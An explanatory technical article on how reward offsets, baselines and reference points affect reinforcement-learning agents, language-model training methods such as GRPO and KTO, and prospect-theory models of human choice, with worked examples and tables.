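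It still ruined learning. The table shows how adding 100 to every reward changed the scores in two of these tasks. The scores exclude these additions. A change of −100% means the trained agent did no better than one acting at random.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, ordinary | HalfCheetah, centred | Humanoid, ordinary | Humanoid, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −93% | +2% | −106% | −3% |
| TD3 | −96% | +4% | −132% | −8% |
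| SAC | −55% | 0% | −114% | −3% |
| PPO | −70% | +4% | −46% | −2% |

Centring also helped a little when there was no offset. SAC gained about 7% on average across 14 of the 15 robot tasks. In the other task, Swimmer, it gained 2,273%, which raised the overall average to 158%. A discount factor of 0.999 still hurt performance in many tasks, though less than without centring.

Removing the endings also made agents fall more often. With SAC, a humanoid trained on ordinary episodes, where a fall ends the episode and loses all later reward, fell about once in 10,000 steps, while one trained without endings fell 164 times but earned 30% more reward per step. In a follow-up, raising the penalty for a fall from 1 to 100 cut the number of falls from 215 to 2 and hardly changed the robot's other rewards, so most of those falls had not helped it earn more.

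Naik and colleagues warn against centring rewards in tasks that end. If every step until the goal earns −1, subtracting the average makes every reward 0, so the agent gets the same return whether or not it reaches the goal.

### Baselines in policy gradients

Policy-gradient algorithms don't need value estimates. They adjust the policy's parameters so that actions with good results become more likely. The simplest one, REINFORCE, changes the parameters after each action a in proportion to

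(r − b)∇log π(a),

where π(a) is the action's probability, ∇log π(a) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and b is the baseline.

The baseline doesn't affect the average update, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. Its contribution is −b times the average of ∇log π(a), and that average is zero:

Σ π(a)∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), and the last uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. For a single choice, adding c to the reward is the same as lowering the baseline by c, so an offset doesn't change the average update either. The proof doesn't cover an offset added on every step of an episode whose length the agent controls, because the total offset then depends on the agent's actions.

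Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2021) found in *Beyond Variance Reduction* that the baseline does more than reduce the variance of the updates, which is the role textbooks usually give it. Suppose an agent chooses between A, which gives a reward of 1, and B, which gives a reward of 0. It picks each with probability 0.5, and one parameter controls these probabilities. The table shows how far each choice moves that parameter towards A.

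| Baseline | After drawing A | After drawing B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 |

The first and third baselines have the same average and variance. With the low baseline, any action the agent draws becomes more likely, even B. A few unlucky draws of B can therefore make B so common that the agent hardly ever draws A again. With the high baseline, any action the agent draws becomes less likely, so the agent keeps trying both.

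Chung and colleagues called the first kind of behaviour committal and the second non-committal. For a variant called the natural policy gradient, they gave a three-armed bandit in which the baseline with the lowest variance has a positive probability of leading to an inferior arm, while another baseline with higher variance always leads to the best one. The proof above remains correct, but it describes the average over possible updates, whereas an agent makes one series of updates, each of which changes what it samples next.

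### Offsets that cancel within a group

Training a language model often uses a baseline that removes offsets completely. GRPO compares each answer's single reward r with those of the other answers in its group:

A = (r − mean)/standard deviation.

Adding c to every reward raises the mean by c and doesn't change the standard deviation. A is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so it stays the same. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give A the values 1, −1, −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 6, 5, 5 and 6.

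*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) sets out the formulas for more than 20 such methods. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and RLOO compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others. Offsets cancel in both, but not with a fixed baseline. If rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, a fixed baseline of 0.2 gives each success a weight of 0.8 and each failure a weight of −0.2. Adding 1 to both rewards changes the weights to 1.8 and 0.8, so the algorithm now reinforces failures too, though less strongly than successes.

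With the group mean as baseline, successes and failures have equal and opposite total weight. If 30% of the answers are correct, each correct answer has a weight of 0.7 and each wrong one −0.3, so the totals are proportional to 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.7 × −0.3. A designer who wants to emphasize successes or failures has to change the weights after subtracting the mean.

Decugis and colleagues scaled the weight on failures while training models on 25,000 programming problems. Reducing this weight made the models' answers less varied, because correct answers resemble one another. Increasing it sped up early learning, but the gains didn't last, and the models later solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts.

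### Data from another policy

Writing and checking answers is slow, so developers often train a model on answers from an older version of itself. The proof about baselines then fails, because it requires an average under the current policy π, but the data come from the older policy μ.

In the simplest case, the policy has an adjustable score for each answer, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. The average of ∇log π for the score of answer y is then μ(y) − π(y), where μ is the old policy and π is the current one. This is zero when the two policies are the same. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ(μ(y) − π(y)) to the update, which raises the scores of answers that the current policy gives less often than the old one and lowers the scores of those it gives more often. A lower baseline therefore makes the model imitate the older version. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy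 Algorithm* (2025) also interprets this as REINFORCE plus an imitation term.

A positive δ here means a baseline below the mean. Decugis and colleagues use the opposite sign, so their positive shifts, which they describe as emphasizing failures, correspond to a negative δ.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, derived the final policy that training on fixed data produces for any baseline V. If V is below the data's average reward, the calculation starts with μ(y)(r(y) − V) for each answer y, where μ(y) is the answer's probability in the data and r(y) is its reward. It then subtracts the same number from all these values and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the results add up to the average reward minus V. Dividing each result by that total gives the answer's probability under the final policy.

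Suppose the old policy gives the best answer (reward 1) 10% of the time, a decent answer (reward 0.8) 60% of the time and a bad answer (reward 0) 30% of the time. Its average reward is 0.58.

| Baseline | Best answer | Decent answer | Bad answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 68% | 19% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 17% | 83% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

All three baselines improve on the old policy. But with a baseline of 0.5, the best answer disappears, because the decent one was so much more common in the data. If the model produces the data for another round, that data won't contain the best answer, so the model can't recover it. A baseline can also be too low. After ten rounds, the best answer's share reaches 61% with a baseline of 0 but only 32% with −1.

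Once the baseline reaches the average reward of the data, the policy usually collapses to a single answer and may end up worse than the old policy. In this example, a baseline of 1 can lead to the bad answer if the model strongly favours it at the start. Arnal and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the baseline below the average, and their experiments on bandits and on two language models, Llama 8B and Qwen 3B, supported this.

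A separate test had mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the lowered baseline with GRPO on old data. The lowered baseline had a higher average score on seven mathematics benchmarks, 48.4% against 46.4%. It scored 79.2% on MATH500, where GRPO scored 70.2%, but it scored lower than GRPO on the three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME, by up to 4.5 points.

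Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, studied the case with no baseline, where the model takes S training steps on each batch before producing a new one. They proved that in bandits this leads to the best action for any fixed S, given enough new batches and small enough steps. Reusing old data can even speed up learning. When the best of K actions starts with a tiny probability x, a model trained on fresh data at every step can stay near inferior actions for a number of steps that grows like 1/x^(K−1). With a suitable S, the number grows only like (1/x)log(1/x). For x = 0.01 and three actions, that is roughly 10,000 steps against 460, ignoring constant factors.

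The proof assumes that every action's average reward is positive. Each batch then moves the policy towards a target, which is calculated by multiplying each action's probability by its reward and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the best action's reward is 1 and the policy's average reward is 0.1, the best action's target is ten times its current probability. Subtracting a constant from the rewards could make some of the products negative, so they would no longer be valid probabilities. The guarantee therefore depends on the offset, even though an offset doesn't change which action is best.

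### A lower baseline as pessimism

For a broad class of methods, *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) identifies two ways to ensure that a model that has reached the best policy stays there when trained on old data.

The first is to multiply each update by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. This restores the proof about baselines, but the ratios for long answers vary enormously. If the current policy makes each of an answer's 100 tokens 10% more likely, the ratio is about 13,800.

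The second is to penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence. The best policy under this penalty balances reward against distance, so the reward minus the penalty is the same for every answer. If the baseline is the mean of these adjusted rewards, every update at the best policy is zero, whichever policy produced the data.

Lowering that baseline by δ moves the resting point slightly, but it helps by reducing the probability of answers that hardly occur in the data. For such an answer, μ(y) is close to zero, so the added term δ(μ(y) − π(y)) is roughly −δπ(y). Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, lowering the baseline is equivalent to a contest. An opponent picks the reward function that is worst for the model's policy while still fitting the data reasonably well, and the model picks the policy that does best against such an opponent.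 Researchers call this pessimism, because it treats answers as poor when there is little evidence about them.

Because of the pessimism the shift introduces, the data only have to cover a good policy to guarantee that the model does nearly as well as that policy. Without the shift, the guarantee requires the data to cover the answers of every policy the model might adopt.

The shift in the theorem is (m − 1)/(2m√n) for n questions with m answers each. With 10,000 questions and eight answers, that is about 0.004, so in theory a small shift is enough, and it shrinks as the number of questions grows. The paper has no experiments, and its results require the KL penalty and deterministic transitions. Generating text alone meets the second condition, because adding a given token to a text has only one possible result, but using a web browser may not.

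### The hot stove effect

Learners that choose their own data can also come to avoid risk without disliking it. James March described this in *Learning to Be Risk Averse* (1996), and he and Jerker Denrell named it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

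Suppose a safe option always pays 0 and a variable one pays +1 or −1 with equal chances. A learner starts by expecting 0 from both, tracks the average result of each, and picks the higher, choosing at random when they are equal. If the variable option's average falls below 0, the learner stops choosing it, so the low average is never corrected even though it was only bad luck. Half of such learners stop after one try of the variable option, three quarters stop within nine, and all of them eventually stop.

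Good luck doesn't cancel this effect, because a learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and so corrects its estimate. If the variable option wins 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.2 higher than the safe option's, but two thirds of the learners still abandon it.

An offset can change this result, even though it adds the same amount to both options. If the chances are equal again and every payment is raised by 5, while the learner still expects 0, whichever option it tries first pays at least 4. It stays with that option, so half of the learners end up with the variable one. If every payment is lowered by 5 instead, both options pay less than the learner expects, so it tries both. It then abandons the variable option as soon as that option's average falls below the safe one's, and all of the learners again end up with the safe option. So although a negative offset helps an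 agent discover a better option, it doesn't stop the agent from giving up on an option after unlucky payments.

The pattern also depends on whether the large outcomes are good or bad. When these learners choose between a sure 1 and a 10% chance of 10, about 91% settle on the sure payment, because most tries of the gamble give nothing. When the choice is between a sure loss of 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, a learner that has tried the sure loss prefers the gamble until its first large loss, which takes ten tries on average. It looks risk-seeking at first but eventually settles on the sure loss. In March's simulations, learners similarly favoured safe options among gains and, at least for a time, risky ones among losses.

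In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell proved that even a risk-neutral learner that explores optimally can come to prefer a sure option to a variable one with the same average. Trying an option that looks bad lowers the reward the learner can expect in the short term, so at some point it is sensible to stop, even though the poor results may have been bad luck. He also showed that learners take more risks if they can see what a rejected option would have yielded, because they can then correct a bad first impression without choosing that option again.

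## Reference points and loss aversion in prospect theory

The hot stove effect needs a learner that has to find out the odds by trying, but people treat gains and losses differently even when they know the exact odds. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, explains this with a reference point, often what the person has now, against which they count outcomes as gains or losses. Adding a constant to every outcome can turn a loss into a gain, so it can change a person's choice even where it could never change the choice of an agent maximising expected return.

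### Choices that flip with the sign

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked students and academic staff to make hypothetical choices involving gains and losses in Israeli pounds. A typical family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, although the gamble's average gain was 3,200. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble's average loss was 3,200.

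Kahneman and Tversky called this reversal the reflection effect. A general dislike of uncertainty can't explain it, because almost everyone rejected the certain loss even though it had a better average and no variance. With tiny probabilities, preferences still reversed, but in the other direction. Most people preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of winning 3,000, but a 0.2% chance of losing 3,000 to a 0.1% chance of losing 6,000.

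Wording alone can make the same outcome look like a gain or a loss. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) told students about a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group read about the lives each programme would save, and another read about the deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose certain option | Chose gamble |
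|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

The two rows describe the same programmes. The first wording puts the reference point at 600 deaths, so every outcome is a gain or zero. The second puts it at no deaths, so every outcome is a loss or zero.

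### The value function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory its usual formula. They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and certain sums, and fitted a value function to each student's choices. With the median estimates it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains,

v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses,

where x is the distance from the reference point.

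The exponent of 0.88 makes each further unit matter a little less than the one before, so the value function is concave for gains, which favours sure gains, and convex for losses, which favours gambling. In the disease problem, the gamble is worth only 88% as much as saving 200 people for certain. If the outcomes are described as deaths instead, the gamble is 95% as bad as losing 400 people for certain. The loss weight of 2.25 does not affect either comparison, because no option mixes gains with losses.

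The loss weight matters when a gamble can end on either side of the reference point. It expresses loss aversion, or giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible win was at least $202.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. Under the 1992 estimates, a 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5%, while an 80% chance counts as about 61% for a gain and 67% for a loss. These weights are needed, along with the value function, to explain the choice between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, because with the value function's exponent alone, the gamble would be valued about 3% higher than the certain gain.

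### One gamble with three zero points

To isolate the effect of the reference point, take a simpler agent that uses the true probabilities, counts a gain at face value and multiplies a loss by 2.25. It can have 0 for certain or take a gamble with even chances of +10 and −8. The gamble is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 8 = 5 − 9 = −4,

so the agent refuses. Now add 20 to every outcome, or subtract 20, and leave the reference point at zero.

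| Constant | Certain outcome | Gamble | Value of certain outcome | Value of gamble | Loss-averse agent | Expected-value maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +10 or −8 | 0 | −4 | Refuses | Accepts (1 against 0) |
| +20 | 20 | 30 or 12 | 20 | 21 | Accepts | Accepts (21 against 20) |
| −20 | −20 | −10 or −28 | −45 | −42.75 | Accepts | Accepts (−19 against −20) |

After either shift, all three outcomes are on the same side of the reference point, so the agent weights them equally and chooses like an expected-value maximiser. It refuses the gamble only when the constant is between −6.4 and +6.4.

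Its implied risk tolerance also changes. If v(G) replaces the return G in the usual formula, the highest acceptable chance of the bad outcome is 10/28, or about 36%, when no constant is added. After either shift, it rises to 10/18, or about 56%. The standard agent's tolerance is 10/18 with or without a shift.

The full 1992 model wouldn't match the table exactly. Its decision weights give the better of two equally likely gains only 42% of the weight, so the agent would refuse the gamble after the shift of +20, though it would still accept after the shift of −20.

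Experiments on people show similar effects. Kahneman and Tversky cite an earlier study by Williams in which people were indifferent between 0 and a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. The same people were indifferent between a certain loss of 100 and a gamble with an 80% chance of losing 200 and otherwise losing nothing. Each outcome in the second choice is 100 lower than in the first, and people tolerated an 80% chance of the worse outcome instead of 35%.

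In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman tested whether adding a constant to every outcome changes how people compare gambles. The first gamble gave students an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The second gave an even chance of losing $50 or winning a prize, and the students named the prize that would make the two gambles equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so they wanted $62 more in possible winnings to accept $30 more in possible losses. Another problem added $70 to every fixed amount, so the first gamble paid $50 or $120 and the second paid $20 or the prize, again with even chances. The median answer would have been $182 if the added $70 had made no difference, but it was $149. When all the outcomes were gains, the students wanted only $29 more in the better outcome to accept $30 less in the worse one.

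### Why fixed episode lengths no longer help

A reward offset affects the choices of an agent that maximises expected return only through the length of the episode and the value of ending it, so it doesn't change those choices when all episodes have the same length.

A constant reward offset can change the choices of a loss-averse agent with a fixed reference point. If every episode lasts 100 steps, an offset of 0.2 per step adds 20 to every return, and the agent switches from refusing the gamble to accepting it. In a task that never ends, an offset of c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to every discounted return and can have the same effect.

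Risk aversion alone doesn't cause this. Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of −e^(−aG), where G is the return and a is a positive number that sets how cautious it is. Adding k to every return multiplies every utility by the same positive number:

−e^(−a(G + k)) = e^(−ak) × (−e^(−aG)).

Adding a constant to every return can't change how an agent with exponential utility ranks the options. With a = 0.1, the gamble has an expected utility of about −1.30, against −1 for the certain 0, so the agent refuses it whatever the constant. With a = 0.01, it accepts the gamble whatever the constant. Exponential utility can therefore make an agent cautious, as loss aversion can, but the caution doesn't depend on where the designer puts the zero of the return, just as the standard agent's choice doesn't. A per-step offset can still change the agent's choice when episode lengths vary.

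### How potential-based shaping loses its guarantee

Potential-based shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every return from the starting state s₀, so it leaves a standard agent's best policy unchanged. If a loss-averse agent has a fixed reference point, this amount shifts returns relative to that point, as any other added constant would, and so can change which policy the agent prefers.

If the starting state in the example has a potential of 20 and the end of the episode has the required potential of zero, shaping subtracts 20 from each return. The outcomes become −20 for certain and −10 or −28 for the gamble, and the agent accepts a gamble it would have refused without shaping. A starting potential of −20 adds 20 to each return and also leads the agent to accept the gamble. The shaping rewards cancel along the way, as the theorem requires, but the theorem also assumes that the amount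 left over doesn't affect the agent's choices.

The designer can restore the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at every starting state, or by moving the reference point by −Φ(s₀) as well. Both repairs work only if the agent applies its value function to the total return. If it applies the function to each reward separately, the shaping rewards no longer cancel. Without discounting, a step that gains 3 in potential and a step back that loses 3 would have a combined value of 3 − 6.75 = −3.75, so the agent would have a new reason to avoid retracing its steps.

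### Expectations as the reference point

So far the reference point has stayed fixed while the outcomes changed. Kőszegi and Rabin note in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* that economists have also used a person's present position, an earlier position or the average outcome of the chosen gamble as the reference point. The choice of reference point matters because someone who expected a pay rise of $2,000 may regard a rise of $1,000 as a loss.

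Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, take the reference point to be what the person recently expected, and require those expectations to be rational, meaning that people must expect what they will choose. Total utility is the ordinary utility of an outcome plus a gain or loss relative to the expectation. When nothing is uncertain, people in this model choose what gives them the most ordinary utility.

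Take the same gamble, with ordinary utility equal to money and a loss weight of 2.25. A person who plans to refuse it expects 0 and gets 0. A person who plans to take it expects either +10 or −8, and the model compares each possible result with each possible expectation. One time in four, the result is 18 better than the expectation, and one time in four it is 18 worse. The average gain or loss is therefore

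(18 − 2.25 × 18)/4 = −5.625.

Adding the gamble's average of 1 gives a total of −4.625, so refusing is the better plan.

If the person knows in advance that every outcome will be 20 higher, their expectations also rise by 20. The totals become 15.375 for gambling and 20 for refusing, so the gap between them is unchanged. If the 20 comes as a surprise to someone who expected nothing, all the outcomes are gains, and gambling totals 42 against 40 for refusing. Adding a constant therefore changes the choice only until the person comes to expect it.

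Expectations can also keep a person on a worse plan. Someone who expects to take the gamble would value backing out at −7.25, because missing the +10 would feel like a loss, so they would go ahead with it.

### How stable loss aversion is

The loss weight of 2.25 comes from a study of 25 students, but later studies have tested loss aversion on far more people. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The average was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average is between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists lower averages from two earlier, smaller meta-analyses: 1.31 from 17 studies of financial gambles, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of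 consumers' brand choices.

The gamble of +10 or −8 is unattractive at any loss weight above 1.25. The agent clearly refuses it at 1.955, but at 1.31 the gamble's value is only 0.24 below zero, so the agent would accept it if the prize were slightly larger.

Loss weights can vary even when their average has been estimated precisely. In surveys with real money at stake, about half of 3,000 people representative of the US population were willing to take gambles that lost money on average. Most earlier evidence came from students in laboratories, 70–90% of whom were loss-averse.

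The measured weight on losses also depends on the choices researchers offer. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) reviews the evidence. Two meta-analyses, one by Brown and colleagues, found that estimates vary with the range of gains and losses in the experiment. In a 2015 experiment, Walasek and Stewart weakened and even reversed loss aversion by changing how symmetrical that range was. Loss aversion is common, but its weight varies with the experiment, so a designer shouldn't treat 2.25 as a human constant to copy into an agent.

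### Agents that use their own forecasts as the reference

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning agent whose reference point is its own current estimate. Ordinary Q-learning updates the estimated value Q(s, a) of an action in proportion to the prediction error,

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is positive when a step turns out better than expected. Shen and colleagues apply a curved function u to this error first, and update in proportion to u(δ). If u multiplies negative errors by 2.25, bad surprises move the estimate more than good ones of the same size.

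Once learning settles, the average of u(δ) is zero. For the gamble, the estimate m must then satisfy

0.5(10 − m) = 0.5 × 2.25(m + 8),

which gives m = −2.46, so the agent prefers the certain 0. Adding 20 to each outcome raises m to 17.54, still 2.46 below the certain outcome, and subtracting 20 lowers it to −22.46. The agent refuses in all three cases, because its reference point moves with the outcomes. Shen and colleagues require this property as an axiom, and an exponential u gives exponential utility as a special case.

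Potential-based shaping is therefore safe for this agent. With shaping, every Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s). The added reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) cancels the changes in the two estimates, so δ, and therefore u(δ), does not change. The table compares this agent with the others, assuming that the potential is zero at termination.

| What the agent maximises | Constant added to every return | Offset per step when lengths vary | Potential-based shaping |
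|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | No effect | Can change choices | Safe |
| Expected exponential utility of the return | No effect | Can change choices | Safe |
| Expected value of gains and losses from a fixed reference point | Can change choices | Can change choices | Safe if starting states have zero potential |
| Estimates learned from curved prediction errors | No effect | Can change choices | Safe |

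Shen and colleagues tested their agent as a model of human decision-making. Thirty volunteers played 80 rounds of an investment game, with three decisions per round. They could invest up to 3 euros each time, and the amount affected which stock they faced next. Bold investing led to the best sequence of stocks, worth 90 per round on average, while cautious investing led to a sequence that lost 9.75. Seventeen people mostly followed the best sequence, but six mostly followed the worst.

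The prediction-error model fitted these choices far better than ordinary Q-learning, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It improved the statistical score by 500 points, compared with 23 for a model that curved the rewards themselves around a fixed zero. For most players, the fitted curves were concave for good surprises and convex for bad ones, as in prospect theory. This evidence comes from one game, but it suggests that people's reference points followed what they had learned to expect.

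### Agents with a fixed or chosen reference

Other designs apply prospect theory to the whole return. In 2016 L.A. Prashanth and colleagues proposed a method that estimates a policy's prospect-theory value from simulated episodes and adjusts the policy to raise that value. This value isn't a sum of per-step values, so the usual Bellman equation doesn't apply.

With a fixed reference point, the agent also has to remember what it has earned, because past rewards act as a constant added to the return. The gamble of +10 or −8 is attractive to an agent that has already earned 20 and unattractive to one that has earned nothing, even if their situations are otherwise the same.

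*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses prospect-theory agents to represent people in games against agents that maximise expected reward. Each game has two players with two actions each. Some of the prospect-theory agents know the payoffs from the start, while others learn them by Q-learning. Both kinds choose according to prospect-theory value, and the researchers tried several rules for the reference point. In some games the prospect-theory agents' behaviour was barely distinguishable from that of the standard agents, while in others it showed known prospect-theory anomalies or surprised the researchers.

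Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, model players who share a goal but have individual costs, such as electricity customers with a joint carbon target. In their introductory example, the reference point is a reward of zero, and players are risk-averse above it and risk-neutral below it. With these preferences, a customer would be risk-neutral if a modeller recorded their electricity bill as a negative reward. If the modeller instead recorded savings compared with last year's bill, the same customer would be risk-averse whenever the bill fell.

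An engineered system can have a more natural reference point. In *Goal-Oriented Semantic Resource Allocation with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, Vaidanis, Stavrou and Kountouris (2025) divide transmission power among wireless channels, and each agent judges its signal quality against a reference level. They find that an agent with the standard prospect-theory curve does best to spread risk evenly over the available sources when above the reference point, and to concentrate everything on one source when below it. For the power problem, they use exponential utility with a steeper slope below the reference level. This utility is concave on both sides, so the agent remains cautious after a loss. But because the slope changes at a fixed level, adding a constant can again change the agent's choices.

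### KTO and its reference term

Prospect theory has also given its name to a method for training language models. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from answers that people have marked as good or bad. For each answer it calculates

r = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability. The reference term z is the average of r over the current model's own answers, which is the KL divergence between the two models. The value of a good answer is then

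λσ(β(r − z)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, β sets its steepness and λ is a weight. For a bad answer, r and z change places. Training therefore raises good answers above the reference term and pushes bad ones below it. In practice, the program estimates z by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts, and treats it as a fixed number in each update.

The reference term z is inside the curve, so it affects which examples change the model most, whereas a baseline in a policy gradient drops out of the average update. Answers with r close to z have the strongest effect, and those far above or below it have little. An answer marked as good to which the model still assigns a very low probability therefore changes the model only slightly. This helps if the mark was a mistake but hinders learning if the answer was a hard, correct example.

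KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, but it isn't loss-averse by default. It weights good and bad answers separately, and Ethayarajh and colleagues normally set both weights to 1. When the data contain more of one kind, they recommend adjusting the weights so that good answers count for at least as much in total as bad ones.

In their tests, KTO matched or beat DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs of answers, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The evidence since then is less favourable. When Yu Meng and colleagues compared many such methods later in 2024, KTO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, in all four of their model setups. KTO's clearest advantage is that it can use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which DPO can't.

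### When a reference point is worth having

A reference point is easiest to justify in a model of people. A program that predicts how drivers, investors or customers will behave must reproduce even their inconsistent choices, and Shen and colleagues' results show how much a standard learner can miss.

It is also reasonable when zero marks a real threshold, such as a budget, a debt limit or a minimum signal strength. Falling below it may do harm that a plain sum of rewards would understate. The designer then has to keep the reference point aligned with that threshold whenever an offset, shaping term or change of units shifts the returns.

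Prospect theory's value function has a serious flaw as a general safeguard against losses. It is convex for losses, so an agent that used it would be most reckless when it was already behind. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper gives the example of someone who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet that would win $140. With the 1992 value function and true probabilities, someone who measures outcomes from their current position needs an 18% chance of winning to take the bet. Someone who still counts the day's losses needs only 5.9%, which is less than the 6.7% at which the bet breaks even on average.

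A reference point can also make an agent choose a combination of options that is worse whatever happens. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. In the first, 84% took a certain $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $750. Most people (73%) made both of these choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the researchers showed 86 other people the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

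An agent that makes many separate decisions could accumulate such losses without any single choice looking unreasonable. A designer who only wants the agent to avoid disasters can lower the reward for the disaster or use an exponential utility, neither of which ties the agent's caution to a fixed zero. Loss-averse behaviour also does not prove that an agent has a reference point. Chen shows that a risk-neutral agent can behave in much the same way when it might be ruined.

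## How the possibility of ruin makes a risk-neutral agent cautious or reckless

An agent that simply adds up its rewards can still look cautious or reckless if running out of a resource ends its episode. Suppose it holds reserves of fuel or money and gets a reward of 1 for each period it survives. In each period it can play safe, which uses up one unit, or gamble, which gains three units with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses three. If its reserves fall to zero or below, it is ruined and earns nothing more.

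The gamble loses 1.8 units on average, while the safe action loses only 1. But an agent with one unit left should gamble, because playing safe means certain ruin. Without discounting, the best policy is to play safe until the last unit and then gamble, which gives an agent with n units an expected return of n. At one unit, a win earns 1 for the period and leaves four units, which are worth another 4, so the gamble is worth 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 1, while playing safe is worth 0.

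The value function rises in a straight line above zero and is flat below it, since owing two units is no worse than having none. For an agent with one unit, a win raises the value by 3 and a loss lowers it by only 1. The bend at zero makes the gamble worthwhile, although the rewards are linear.

If the agent instead gets −1 for each period it survives, it prefers ruin. With one unit it plays safe, because playing safe ends the episode at once. With two units it gambles, because an 80% chance of immediate ruin is better than surviving another period for certain.

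### Growth and decline

Chen studies a model in which the state S is the agent's distance from ruin and each reward is the change in S. The safe action changes S by a fixed amount s. The risky one raises it by w with probability p and otherwise lowers it by l. The value of a state is the larger of

safe: s + γV(S + s)

risky: p[w + γV(S + w)] + (1 − p)[−l + γV(S − l)],

and ruin has a fixed value of zero or less. In a growth regime both actions gain on average and the risky one gains more. In a decline regime both lose on average and the risky one loses more. The table shows Chen's main example of each, with γ = 0.95.

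| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 (65%) or −30 (35%) | +30 (40%) or −50 (60%) |
| Average of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Value of ruin | −100 | −100,000 |
| Best action near ruin | Safe in the nearest 30 states | Risky in the nearest 16 states |
| Best action elsewhere | Risky | Safe |

In the growth example, a loss of 30 ruins any agent with 30 units or fewer. An agent with one unit therefore takes 30 safe steps, reaching 31 units, before its first gamble. Even if it loses, it still has one unit, so it never goes bust. Its value at one unit is about 29, compared with about 3 if it gambled immediately.

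The value function in this example is S-shaped. In the safe zone it gets steeper, because each step brings the agent closer to the more profitable action, so discounting reduces that action's value less. The first safe step raises the value by about 0.5 and the last by about 2. Beyond the safe zone the curve flattens towards 102, the value of gambling forever with no danger of ruin.

In decline, every policy ends in ruin, so the agent can only postpone it. In the 16 states nearest ruin, the safe action causes ruin immediately and is worth about −95,000. The gamble is worth more, about −87,000, because a win delays the penalty and discounting makes a later penalty smaller. The value function here has no S-shape and rises in steps that get smaller further from ruin.

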